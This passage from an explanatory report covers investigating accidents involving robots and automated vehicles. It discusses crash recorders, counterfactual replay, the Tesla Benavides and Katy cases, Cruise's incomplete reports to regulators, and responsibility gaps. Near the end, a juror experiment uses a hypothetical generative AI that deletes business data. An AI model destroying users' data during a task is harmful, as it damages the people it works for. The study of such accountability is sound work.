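These tests show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much it improves their conclusions. The project would have needed a second team investigating the same accident without the log to measure that. The exoskeleton investigation was also not fully independent, because the 2020 plan excluded project researchers from the investigating team, but Carl Macrae, who co-wrote the plan, led the investigation.

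### From evidence to causes

The project also proposed a procedure for investigating real accidents. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) divide an investigation into gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, putting remedies in place. They recommend a team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer.

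To analyse the facts, the team would use why-because analysis, a method that the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed for complex systems:

1. List the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not.
2. Put the accident at the top of a diagram. If there was more than one accident, give each its own place.
3. Below each event, add the factors that led to it.
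4. Test each link by asking whether the event would still have happened without that factor.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with the fictional case of Rose, an elderly woman who falls from a chair while reaching into a cupboard. Her care robot fails to call for help. The investigators treat the fall and the missing alarm as separate accidents and find that the robot did not cause the fall.

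The alarm failed because a cleaner's disinfectant had damaged the robot's sensors, Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, and the robot had lost its connection to the hub that linked the devices in her home. The log showed that the robot had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the requests.

The diagram helps the investigators decide what to fix first. Working sensors would not have been enough, because the robot also needed the hub to send an alarm. The bracelet relied on the hub too. They therefore prioritize a backup connection and put their advice about disinfectant last.

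The purpose of such an investigation is to prevent future accidents. In aviation, investigators keep their work separate from inquiries into blame and liability, so that people feel able to speak openly. A good reconstruction may therefore not lead to compensation or punishment unless a court or regulator makes its own findings.

### What vehicle recorders store

A vehicle's "black box" usually means an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, braking and airbag deployment around a crash. It was designed for cars with human drivers, so it can show that a car braked late but not what an automated driving system had detected. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that an automated driving system could be the only witness to a collision.

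UN vehicle rules therefore also provide for a "data storage system for automated driving" (DSSAD). Doherty (2021) says the UN group working on both kinds of recorder wanted the data to help establish the cause of a crash and show the status of the driving system and the driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the group later clarified that a DSSAD is mainly for monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. Others may also use the data to decide liability.

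The new UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026 for countries that choose to apply it, includes requirements for this system. The data that the UN group has said a DSSAD should capture include:

- whether the automated system was in control
- the status of the system and the driver
- malfunctions, failures and any loss of capability
- images from around a triggering event, such as a crash

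GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April correction to the draft that required images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. A May proposal put the same interval into a parallel global regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the UN working party changed the data-recording requirements again before the June vote.

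| | Ordinary crash recorder | DSSAD | Draft ethical black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Show how a vehicle moved in a crash | Monitor safety and show who was in control | Discover how and why a robot caused harm |
| Images | No | Yes, around a triggering event | Optional |
| Reasons for decisions | No | Not among the aims listed above | Optional |
| Period covered | As little as 30 seconds | Seven seconds either side of the event for images | As long as storage allows |

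A seven-second recording would have covered the final approach in Tempe, where the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. In Austin, the Waymo car hit nothing when it passed the school bus, so a recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved no images. Even if passing the bus had triggered a recording, seven seconds might not have been long enough to include the remote agent's wrong answer. To investigate near misses and illegal manoeuvres, a recorder needs triggers other than a crash, and it should save the messages between the vehicle and its remote staff.

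### The Tesla crash in Texas, 2026

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where drivers have to turn right. It went straight and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 driver-assistance system. The woman's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology had failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026).

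Data from the car resolved part of this dispute. *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, states that the driver had engaged the system but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles per hour (113 kilometres per hour) in a 30-mile-per-hour zone.

This case shows why a recorder needs to store more than whether automation was on. The driver had engaged the system, as he said, so a record of only "self-driving on" would have seemed to support his account. But the pedal reading showed that he had demanded the speed himself.

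The pedal reading does not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might, for example, have mistaken it for the brake or fallen ill. The reading also cannot settle whether Tesla should have designed the car to resist full acceleration towards a house. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary report in July. By then, police had arrested the driver for manslaughter, and he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

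### Replaying the scene with one thing changed

If nobody had touched the pedals and a neural network had planned the path into the house, the recorder could show the camera images and the path the network produced, but not why the network produced it.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an early paper in support of the ethical black box, predicted that recording a robot's internal states would let investigators discover exactly why it had made a wrong decision. That is realistic for a robot that checks its actions against written rules, because the record can show which rule it applied. If a neural network controls the robot, a recorder could store the network's activations, but perhaps nobody knows what most of those numbers represent.

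Investigators can instead use counterfactual interrogation. They replay the recorded scene with one thing changed and see whether the machine would still have acted as it did. For the hospital robot, they would:

1. Load the same version of the software and give it the recorded sensor data, along with anything it had stored from earlier moments.
2. Run it without changes. If it does not reproduce the original decision, the record is incomplete or the software's behaviour is partly random.
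3. Change one thing, such as removing the bed from the images, and run it again.
4. If the software's behaviour is partly random, repeat both versions many times and compare how often the robot brakes.

If the robot brakes in time when the bed is removed, the bed contributed to the late braking. Investigators may still not know how the network confused the bed with the visitor, but the manufacturer would know which situations to test.

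If removing the bed makes no difference, investigators cannot yet rule it out as a cause. Suppose a dirty lens and the bed were each enough to delay the braking. Removing the bed or cleaning the lens alone would change nothing, because the other problem would still delay the braking. Investigators would have to change both at once to discover that either mattered. The same problem affects step 4 of why-because analysis.

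Replay requires a much more detailed record than the draft standard does. The standard requires the recorder's version to be logged but makes the robot's version optional. One picture every ten seconds is also not enough to reproduce a decision that took half a second. A manufacturer that regularly updates the robot's software must also keep the old versions for replay.

### Measuring whether behaviour looks intentional

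Replay can also help investigators judge whether a collision looks like an accident or like something the machine was steering towards. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a way to measure this, and Cano Córdoba (2025) develops it in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on safe and accountable autonomous systems.

The method does not assume that a robot has thoughts or wishes. It compares the robot's behaviour with the best and worst it could have done, using a model of the situation that gives the probability of each outcome. It relies on two measures:

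Scope of agency = highest possible chance of the event − lowest possible chance

Intention quotient = (chance given the robot's behaviour − lowest possible chance) ÷ scope of agency

The scope of agency measures how much the robot could influence the event. If a collision was almost certain whatever the robot did, investigators can learn little from its behaviour. The intention quotient ranges from 0, if the robot did everything possible to avoid the event, to 1, if it did everything possible to cause it.

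Suppose a simulation starts when the hospital robot is 1.2 metres from the visitor. If the robot brakes as hard as possible, it still has a 10% chance of hitting her, because she may step back again. If it tries to hit her, the chance is 90%. With its actual software, the chance is 50%. The scope of agency is 90 − 10 = 80 percentage points, and the intention quotient is (50 − 10) ÷ 80 = 0.5.

Investigators set thresholds for drawing conclusions. In this example, they require a scope of agency of at least 50 points. They treat a quotient of 0.7 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and one of 0.3 or less as evidence against it. A quotient of 0.5 is inconclusive, so they generate similar scenarios and average the results. The numbers below are invented.

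| Scenario | Lowest chance of collision | Highest chance | Chance with the robot's software | Scope of agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80 points | 0.5 |
| Robot moves more slowly | 5% | 75% | 12% | 70 points | 0.1 |
| Visitor is further away | 0% | 60% | 12% | 60 points | 0.2 |
| No bed beside the visitor | 10% | 90% | 18% | 80 points | 0.1 |
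| Average | | | | 72.5 points | 0.225 |

The average quotient is below 0.3, so the robot does not appear to have been trying to hit the visitor. The bed is a likely cause, because removing it in the last scenario reduces the chance of a collision from 50% to 18%.

This result would not clear the manufacturer, because the robot's software made a collision in the recorded scene five times as likely as it needed to be. A carelessly designed robot can still produce a low quotient, and a court may care more about the carelessness than about whether the behaviour looked intentional.

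The answer also depends on human choices. A poor model of how visitors move would give the wrong probabilities, and the thresholds are a matter of judgement. Somebody who wanted a low average could add many scenarios in which the robot performs well. Fixing the number of scenarios in advance, as the 2023 method does, only partly prevents this, because somebody could still select scenarios that favour the robot. An independent investigator should therefore choose the scenarios, or at least publish the result for each one.

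### Privacy, cost, storage and tampering

A recorder with a camera and microphone will capture patients, visitors and staff who never agreed to it. The recorder could save images only around an event, as under the UN rules, and overwrite the rest. A hospital could also store distances instead of pictures. But both protections remove evidence. Rose's investigators needed 24 hours of data to see that the connection had been failing, and nobody can replay a camera-based network's decision without its images. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a long record of speeds, distances and faults, and a short one of images.

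Storage is manageable if the machine keeps frequent images only around an event. Each camera image in the draft standard's sample log is 307,200 bytes. One image every ten seconds takes about 2.7 gigabytes a day, and ten a second would take about 265 gigabytes. Keeping ten images a second for only the 14 seconds around an event takes about 43 megabytes.

The recorder must lock those images so that later data cannot overwrite them. In the hospital case, the robot drove on after the accident. Without a lock, a recorder that kept running and stored only the last 30 seconds would have erased the collision before the visitor reached the emergency department.

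Winfield and colleagues respond to concerns about cost by arguing that an open standard and free software would let manufacturers share designs, and that the data would help them find faults and improve their robots. The exoskeleton's recorder was a small processor that sent data to a laptop by Bluetooth. A recorder built to survive a crash or fire would cost more, and so would keeping old software versions for replay. A manufacturer could reasonably spend less on recording for a slow toy than for a robot that weighs as much as a person.

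Tampering is the hardest of these problems. The draft standard gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, which will no longer match if the data changes. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately alters a record can calculate a new code. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* lists protection against tampering among the emerging UN expectations for vehicle data, along with secure access for authorised parties and storage for a defined period.

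A stronger design would give each record a cryptographic checksum calculated partly from the previous record's checksum. Altering one record would then invalidate every later checksum. The manufacturer could still rewrite the whole sequence if it controlled the recorder, so the robot should regularly send its latest checksum to the hospital or another independent party. An investigator could then detect any later change to the earlier records. These checks would not show that the data was true when the robot recorded it. If a dirty lens made a doorway look 0.7 metres wide, a perfectly secure log would preserve the wrong figure.

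## What happens when the manufacturer holds the evidence?

Even if the hospital robot's recorder saved every detail of the accident by the lifts, the injured visitor might learn nothing from it. If the robot sends its logs to the manufacturer's servers and only the manufacturer's software can read them, the visitor has to rely on the manufacturer to describe what they contain.

A manufacturer has good reasons to be accurate, because it needs to find faults and can face penalties for false statements. But it may also owe damages if its logs show a defect. When it says it has no data, outsiders can't easily tell whether the data never existed, an employee searched badly, or somebody is hiding it.

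### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. At about 100 kilometres per hour, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light where the road ended, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

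Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot should not have worked on that road, should have made McGee pay attention, and should have warned him or braked. To support these claims, they wanted to know what the car had detected.

After a crash, a Tesla normally packages its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company, which can turn it into an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and planned to do. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and on a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

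| Date | What happened to the data | What Tesla said |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car uploaded the snapshot within minutes, Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion | Nothing yet |
| June 2019 | A police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre | A technician told him the data was corrupted |
| From May 2023 | The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the augmented video | Tesla supplied some video and logs, but said it could not find a snapshot |
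| May 2024 | The snapshot was still on Tesla's servers | Tesla told the court it had no more log data |
| October 2024 | The plaintiffs' experts recovered the snapshot from the car's Autopilot computer | Tesla later acknowledged that it had had the file all along |

The plaintiffs had obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He searched a copy of the computer's memory and, within minutes, found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

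Tesla said that it normally indexes a snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Its attorney, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told jurors that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it helped Tesla's case.

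The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the file and trying to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom either to rule in their favour without a trial or to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused in April 2025, finding that Tesla had been negligent but that there was not enough evidence that it had wilfully withheld or tried to destroy anything. She ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent obtaining and analysing the data.

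Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* describes the same events as a deliberate cover-up, which goes beyond the judge's finding. Some of the trial evidence looks bad for Tesla. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the server's copy. After finding contradictory evidence, Tesla also withdrew its technician's statement that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. But Tesla (2025) argued in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted.

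Electrek also reports how the police missed the file in 2019. The investigator asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would do and told him what to write in it. The letter did not ask for the snapshot, and the investigator had no way of knowing he should request it.

### What the car had detected

The augmented video showed that the car detected a vehicle about 52 metres ahead and a pedestrian about 35 metres ahead while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. At 100 kilometres per hour, those distances take about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds to cover. The plaintiffs also said in their motion for sanctions that Tesla's log data would prove the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 107 metres away, nearly four seconds before impact.

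According to Electrek, the recovered data included a map that marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Autopilot stayed on, and the plaintiffs' expert found no record of an alert for McGee to take over.

Each side thought the video supported its case. Smith said it proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, said it proved that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

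A rough calculation suggests that both could be right. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 48 metres to stop from that speed. If the Tesla had braked fully when its cameras detected the Tahoe, it might just have stopped in time. If it had sounded an alarm without braking, and McGee had taken one second to start braking, he would have hit the Tahoe at about 70 kilometres per hour. But an attentive driver could probably have seen the flashing light before the car detected the Tahoe, and a warning based on the map could also have come earlier.

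Tesla adds in its motion that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

### What the jury decided

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

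The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried only strict-liability claims, which require no proof of carelessness, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. So the verdict does not establish that Tesla hid the snapshot, and Judge Bloom had already declined to find that it did so deliberately.

Many commentators nevertheless believe that the missing data influenced the jury. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (Tollefson, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs' attorney Todd Poses called the data pivotal. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions of deleted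 data when discussing the punitive award, but also Autopilot's crash history and Tesla's exaggerated claims about the system.

Tesla agrees that the dispute swayed the jury, but it has a reason to say so because it wants a new trial. According to its motion, Judge Bloom ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, yet let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Without evidence from the jurors, nobody can say how much the dispute influenced them.

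In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than Tesla's share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

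### What Cruise left out

Outsiders could not get the evidence in Benavides, and in the Cruise case the company had the full video but gave regulators an incomplete account.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about six metres. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

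Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. At those meetings, Cruise staff tried to play the full video and let regulators draw their own conclusions. Internet problems interrupted or obscured the video in several meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also told journalists that the taxi had braked, but did not tell them about the dragging that followed.

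California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. Its written crash reports are harder to dispute, and the first ones it sent to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive the regulators. Cruise commissioned the report, so readers might reasonably treat that conclusion with caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

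| Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. It stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

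California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident, but the Benavides plaintiffs waited more than five years for their data. A regulator that can stop a company from operating has much more leverage than an injured person who has to sue. But the regulator still had to find out that something was missing. Cruise's statement that the taxi had braked was true, and it gave no one a reason to ask about a second movement.

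### Other barriers to getting evidence

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. It publishes the reports, but companies could ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla routinely asked it to withhold all three. Readers could count Tesla's reported crashes, but they couldn't compare software versions or find out what had happened.

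In 2025, Tesla opposed a Washington Post lawsuit seeking this information and argued that competitors could exploit it. That concern is reasonable for software versions, which could show rivals how quickly a system is improving, but less convincing for descriptions of collisions on public streets. Waymo has allowed NHTSA to publish such descriptions and still runs a large robotaxi business.

Secrecy can also affect court cases. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* describes a separate Florida case about a 2021 crash that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. The judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded orders to produce test records. Four days before a hearing, Tesla supplied about 123,000 pages without file names or metadata, which the judge called "virtually useless". Electrek later mistakenly attributed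 this ruling to the Benavides case. According to flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a personal blog post, the family filed another motion for sanctions in May 2026. The public versions of the motion and Tesla's reply are entirely blacked out.

Even when outsiders have the data, they may be unable to read it. Fortune (2018) reported that federal crash investigators needed Tesla's cooperation because only the company could read the data stored in its cars. The hacker in the Benavides case says Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not recover the data if the same crash happened today.

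Expert analysis can also cost more than a claim is worth. Suppose the hospital visitor could expect $60,000 for her broken wrist, and experts would charge $80,000 to extract and interpret the robot's logs. Even if she were certain to win, suing would make little sense unless the court ordered the manufacturer to pay the experts. People with minor injuries may therefore never find out what the machine recorded. The Benavides plaintiffs could justify years of work because a death and a severe injury might bring millions of dollars.

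Many cases that do go ahead end in confidential settlements. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes one over the death of a driver whose Model S hit a fire engine in California in 2023. A settlement can spare a family a long trial, but it also means no jury examines the evidence in public. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister said they had turned down a large confidential offer because they wanted people to know what had happened.

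### Giving the logs to an independent custodian

One remedy is for the machine to send its crash data to the manufacturer and an independent organisation at the same time. German insurers, for example, have called for an independent trustee to hold data from automated cars. With such a trustee, the Florida investigator could have requested the snapshot in 2019 without relying on Tesla to find it.

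The main objections are privacy, security and cost. A central store of crash images would attract hackers. The trustee would also receive only the data the manufacturer had designed the machine to send, and might need the manufacturer's help to interpret it.

A simpler version would leave the data with the manufacturer but send the trustee a receipt with the file's name, size, time and checksum. The receipt would reveal very little about the crash or the technology. It would prove that the file existed, although it could not restore a file that the manufacturer had lost. According to Electrek, the plaintiffs' experts examined the car's computer and recovered the snapshot's name, checksum and location on Tesla's servers, which helped them force Tesla to produce the original. With a receipt, they could have demanded the file by name at the start of the case.

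### Requiring readable formats

Regulators could also require manufacturers to store crash data in a published format or to supply software that reads it. US rules already require a commercially available reading tool for ordinary crash recorders, but those recorders hold much less data than a Tesla snapshot. With a common format, police forces and insurers could read the data themselves, and experts could reuse their tools across cases, which should make expert analysis cheaper.

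Manufacturers can fairly object that their systems change often and that a detailed standard could expose their designs or quickly become outdated. A simpler standard could cover only what the machine detected, the path it planned, the alerts it gave and what the person did with the controls. Most of the factual questions about the Key Largo crash concerned these four things. The data recorded under such a standard would not show why the network planned that path, so investigators would still need the manufacturer's software to replay the scene.

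### Investigating without assigning blame

A no-blame body such as the NTSB can demand evidence, employs its own experts and has no money at stake. Its findings can also help manufacturers. After the crash in Katy, the NTSB's finding that the driver had overridden the system was more credible than the same claim from Tesla.

But the NTSB investigates only a tiny share of US road crashes, which kill close to 40,000 people a year. It also relies on manufacturers for technical help, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation after the company released information about the crash prematurely. Injured people can use the NTSB's factual records in court, but US law bars them from using its conclusions about probable cause, so they may have to pay their own experts to reach the same conclusions.

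### Penalising companies that lose evidence

Courts can punish a company for losing or withholding evidence. The harshest penalty is to enter judgment against it without a trial. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how a judge did this to AllRide, a self-driving start-up sued by its rival WeRide. AllRide had left on a setting that automatically deleted emails across the company.

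Such penalties are rare, partly because they prevent a court from deciding who is right. According to the law firm Sidley, federal rules allow sanctions for lost electronic evidence only if the company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it and it can't be restored or replaced. The harshest sanctions also require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. A U.S. District Court found that the retailer AutoZone had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case, but imposed lesser sanctions because the company had no such intent.

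In Benavides, the plaintiffs weakened their request for a severe penalty by recovering the snapshot. Judge Bloom reasoned that they now had the data and enough time to use it before the trial. Repaying their costs was fair compensation, but a company has little financial reason to search harder for a missing file if it has to repay only the costs when outsiders find it.

The penalty needed to remove that incentive depends on how likely outsiders are to discover the file:

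Penalty needed = what the company saves if the file stays hidden × (1 − chance of discovery) ÷ chance of discovery

Suppose a missing file would add $10 million to the damages, and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering it. To offset the manufacturer's expected saving from not producing the file, the penalty would have to be 10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = $40 million, which a judge would be unlikely to impose for a careless search. If an independent trustee held a receipt for the file and the chance of discovery rose to 90%, a penalty of about $1.1 million would be enough.

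## Whom do people blame, and do explanations change it?

Suppose the hospital robot's manufacturer hands over all its data, and investigators establish that the robot braked late because its software mistook the visitor for part of the bed. They have found the cause, but somebody still has to decide who is at fault. In Benavides, the jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla. People may also blame the machine, the victim or nobody.

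### Can an accident be nobody's fault?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody deserves the blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between actions on that basis.
2. An ordinary machine's manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.
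3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over the machine, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. In one example, a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a child. Better engineering cannot remove all such errors, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias also doubts that society will give up learning machines, since simpler programs cannot do some of the same jobs.

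The manufacturer could have predicted that a robot pet experimenting with its own movements would sometimes move dangerously, even though it could not have predicted that the pet would hit this particular child. The manufacturer could also have limited the pet's speed. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they do not guarantee that a machine will be error-free. Yet people often deserve blame for taking a risk without knowing whom it will hurt, as drunk drivers do. Matthias does accept, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

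Someone can be responsible for putting a machine into service even if nobody could foresee an accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager who allows a car onto public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict or explain its behaviour. They consider the manager culpable for that decision, but think it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less power over it.

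The philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that some accidents will be nobody's fault, but argue that this is not new. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this. Simpson and Müller would tolerate AI failures if the AI reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person and failed as rarely as technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that it is still unclear what reasonable care means for AI. If engineers decide this alone, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame when the public would disagree.

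Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that there are four responsibility gaps and that explainable software is neither necessary nor sufficient to close them. The table applies their distinctions to the hospital robot.

| Gap | Example | Would a better explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is fairly to blame | Nobody could have predicted that the robot would mistake a visitor for a bed | Not much, because finding the cause afterwards does not show that anyone could have known it before |
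| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to one another | The nurse cannot tell the visitor why the ward's robot hit her | Yes, if it is faithful and the nurse understands it |
| Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body | A public hospital relies on software that only a private company can inspect | Partly, but someone must also be able to make the hospital answer |
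| Active responsibility: people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm | Nobody at the manufacturer thinks of testing for people who step backwards | Hardly, because the failure happens before there is anything to explain |

### Blaming the nearest person

While Matthias asks whom it is fair to blame, Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examines whom people blame in practice. She argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. She calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

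One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The nose rose so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped giving the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

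American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them on that model, but not yet on this aircraft. CNN mentioned this only in the second half of its story.

Elish describes a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

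Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. The pilots and plant operators also made serious mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, so they deserved some of the blame. Matthias and Elish could still both be right, because if nobody clearly deserves the blame for a machine's error, people may blame whoever was closest to it.

### Who gets the blame in experiments

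Experiments on driving do not all support Elish. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the automated system less than the human when the two shared the driving and both made mistakes. But the paper also cites a study by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. The result seems to depend on which human and which machine people compare.

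*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites research suggesting that people blame humans less as automation increases, partly because humans seem to have less control. People still assign some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expect occupants to foresee possible harm.

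Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, asking who would be most responsible if a fully self-driving ambulance crashed.

| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (62%) | 19 (56%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (24%) | 9 (26%) |
| Fire department | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) |

Most of the staff blamed people in their own position, even though the ambulance was driving itself. The 18 who named the crew in both situations gave it an average of about 85% of the responsibility. The staff trusted the ambulance less in emergencies, but 30 of the 34 named the same party in both situations. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that these judgements may reflect ideas about professional duty. One respondent said they would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

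The survey covered only one station, and it did not describe a particular crash or what the crew could have done to prevent it. Some staff may have assumed that the crew would still be supervising the ambulance.

### When people cannot blame the machine

People sometimes blame a machine that cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people redistribute that blame when a court cannot assign it to the machine. They recruited 199 US adults online to act as jurors. Each juror read two of four cases involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deleted business data, and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

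Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the fault in one case the same way, giving the AI 15%, but responded differently when they had to reassign that 15%.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
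| Second participant, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
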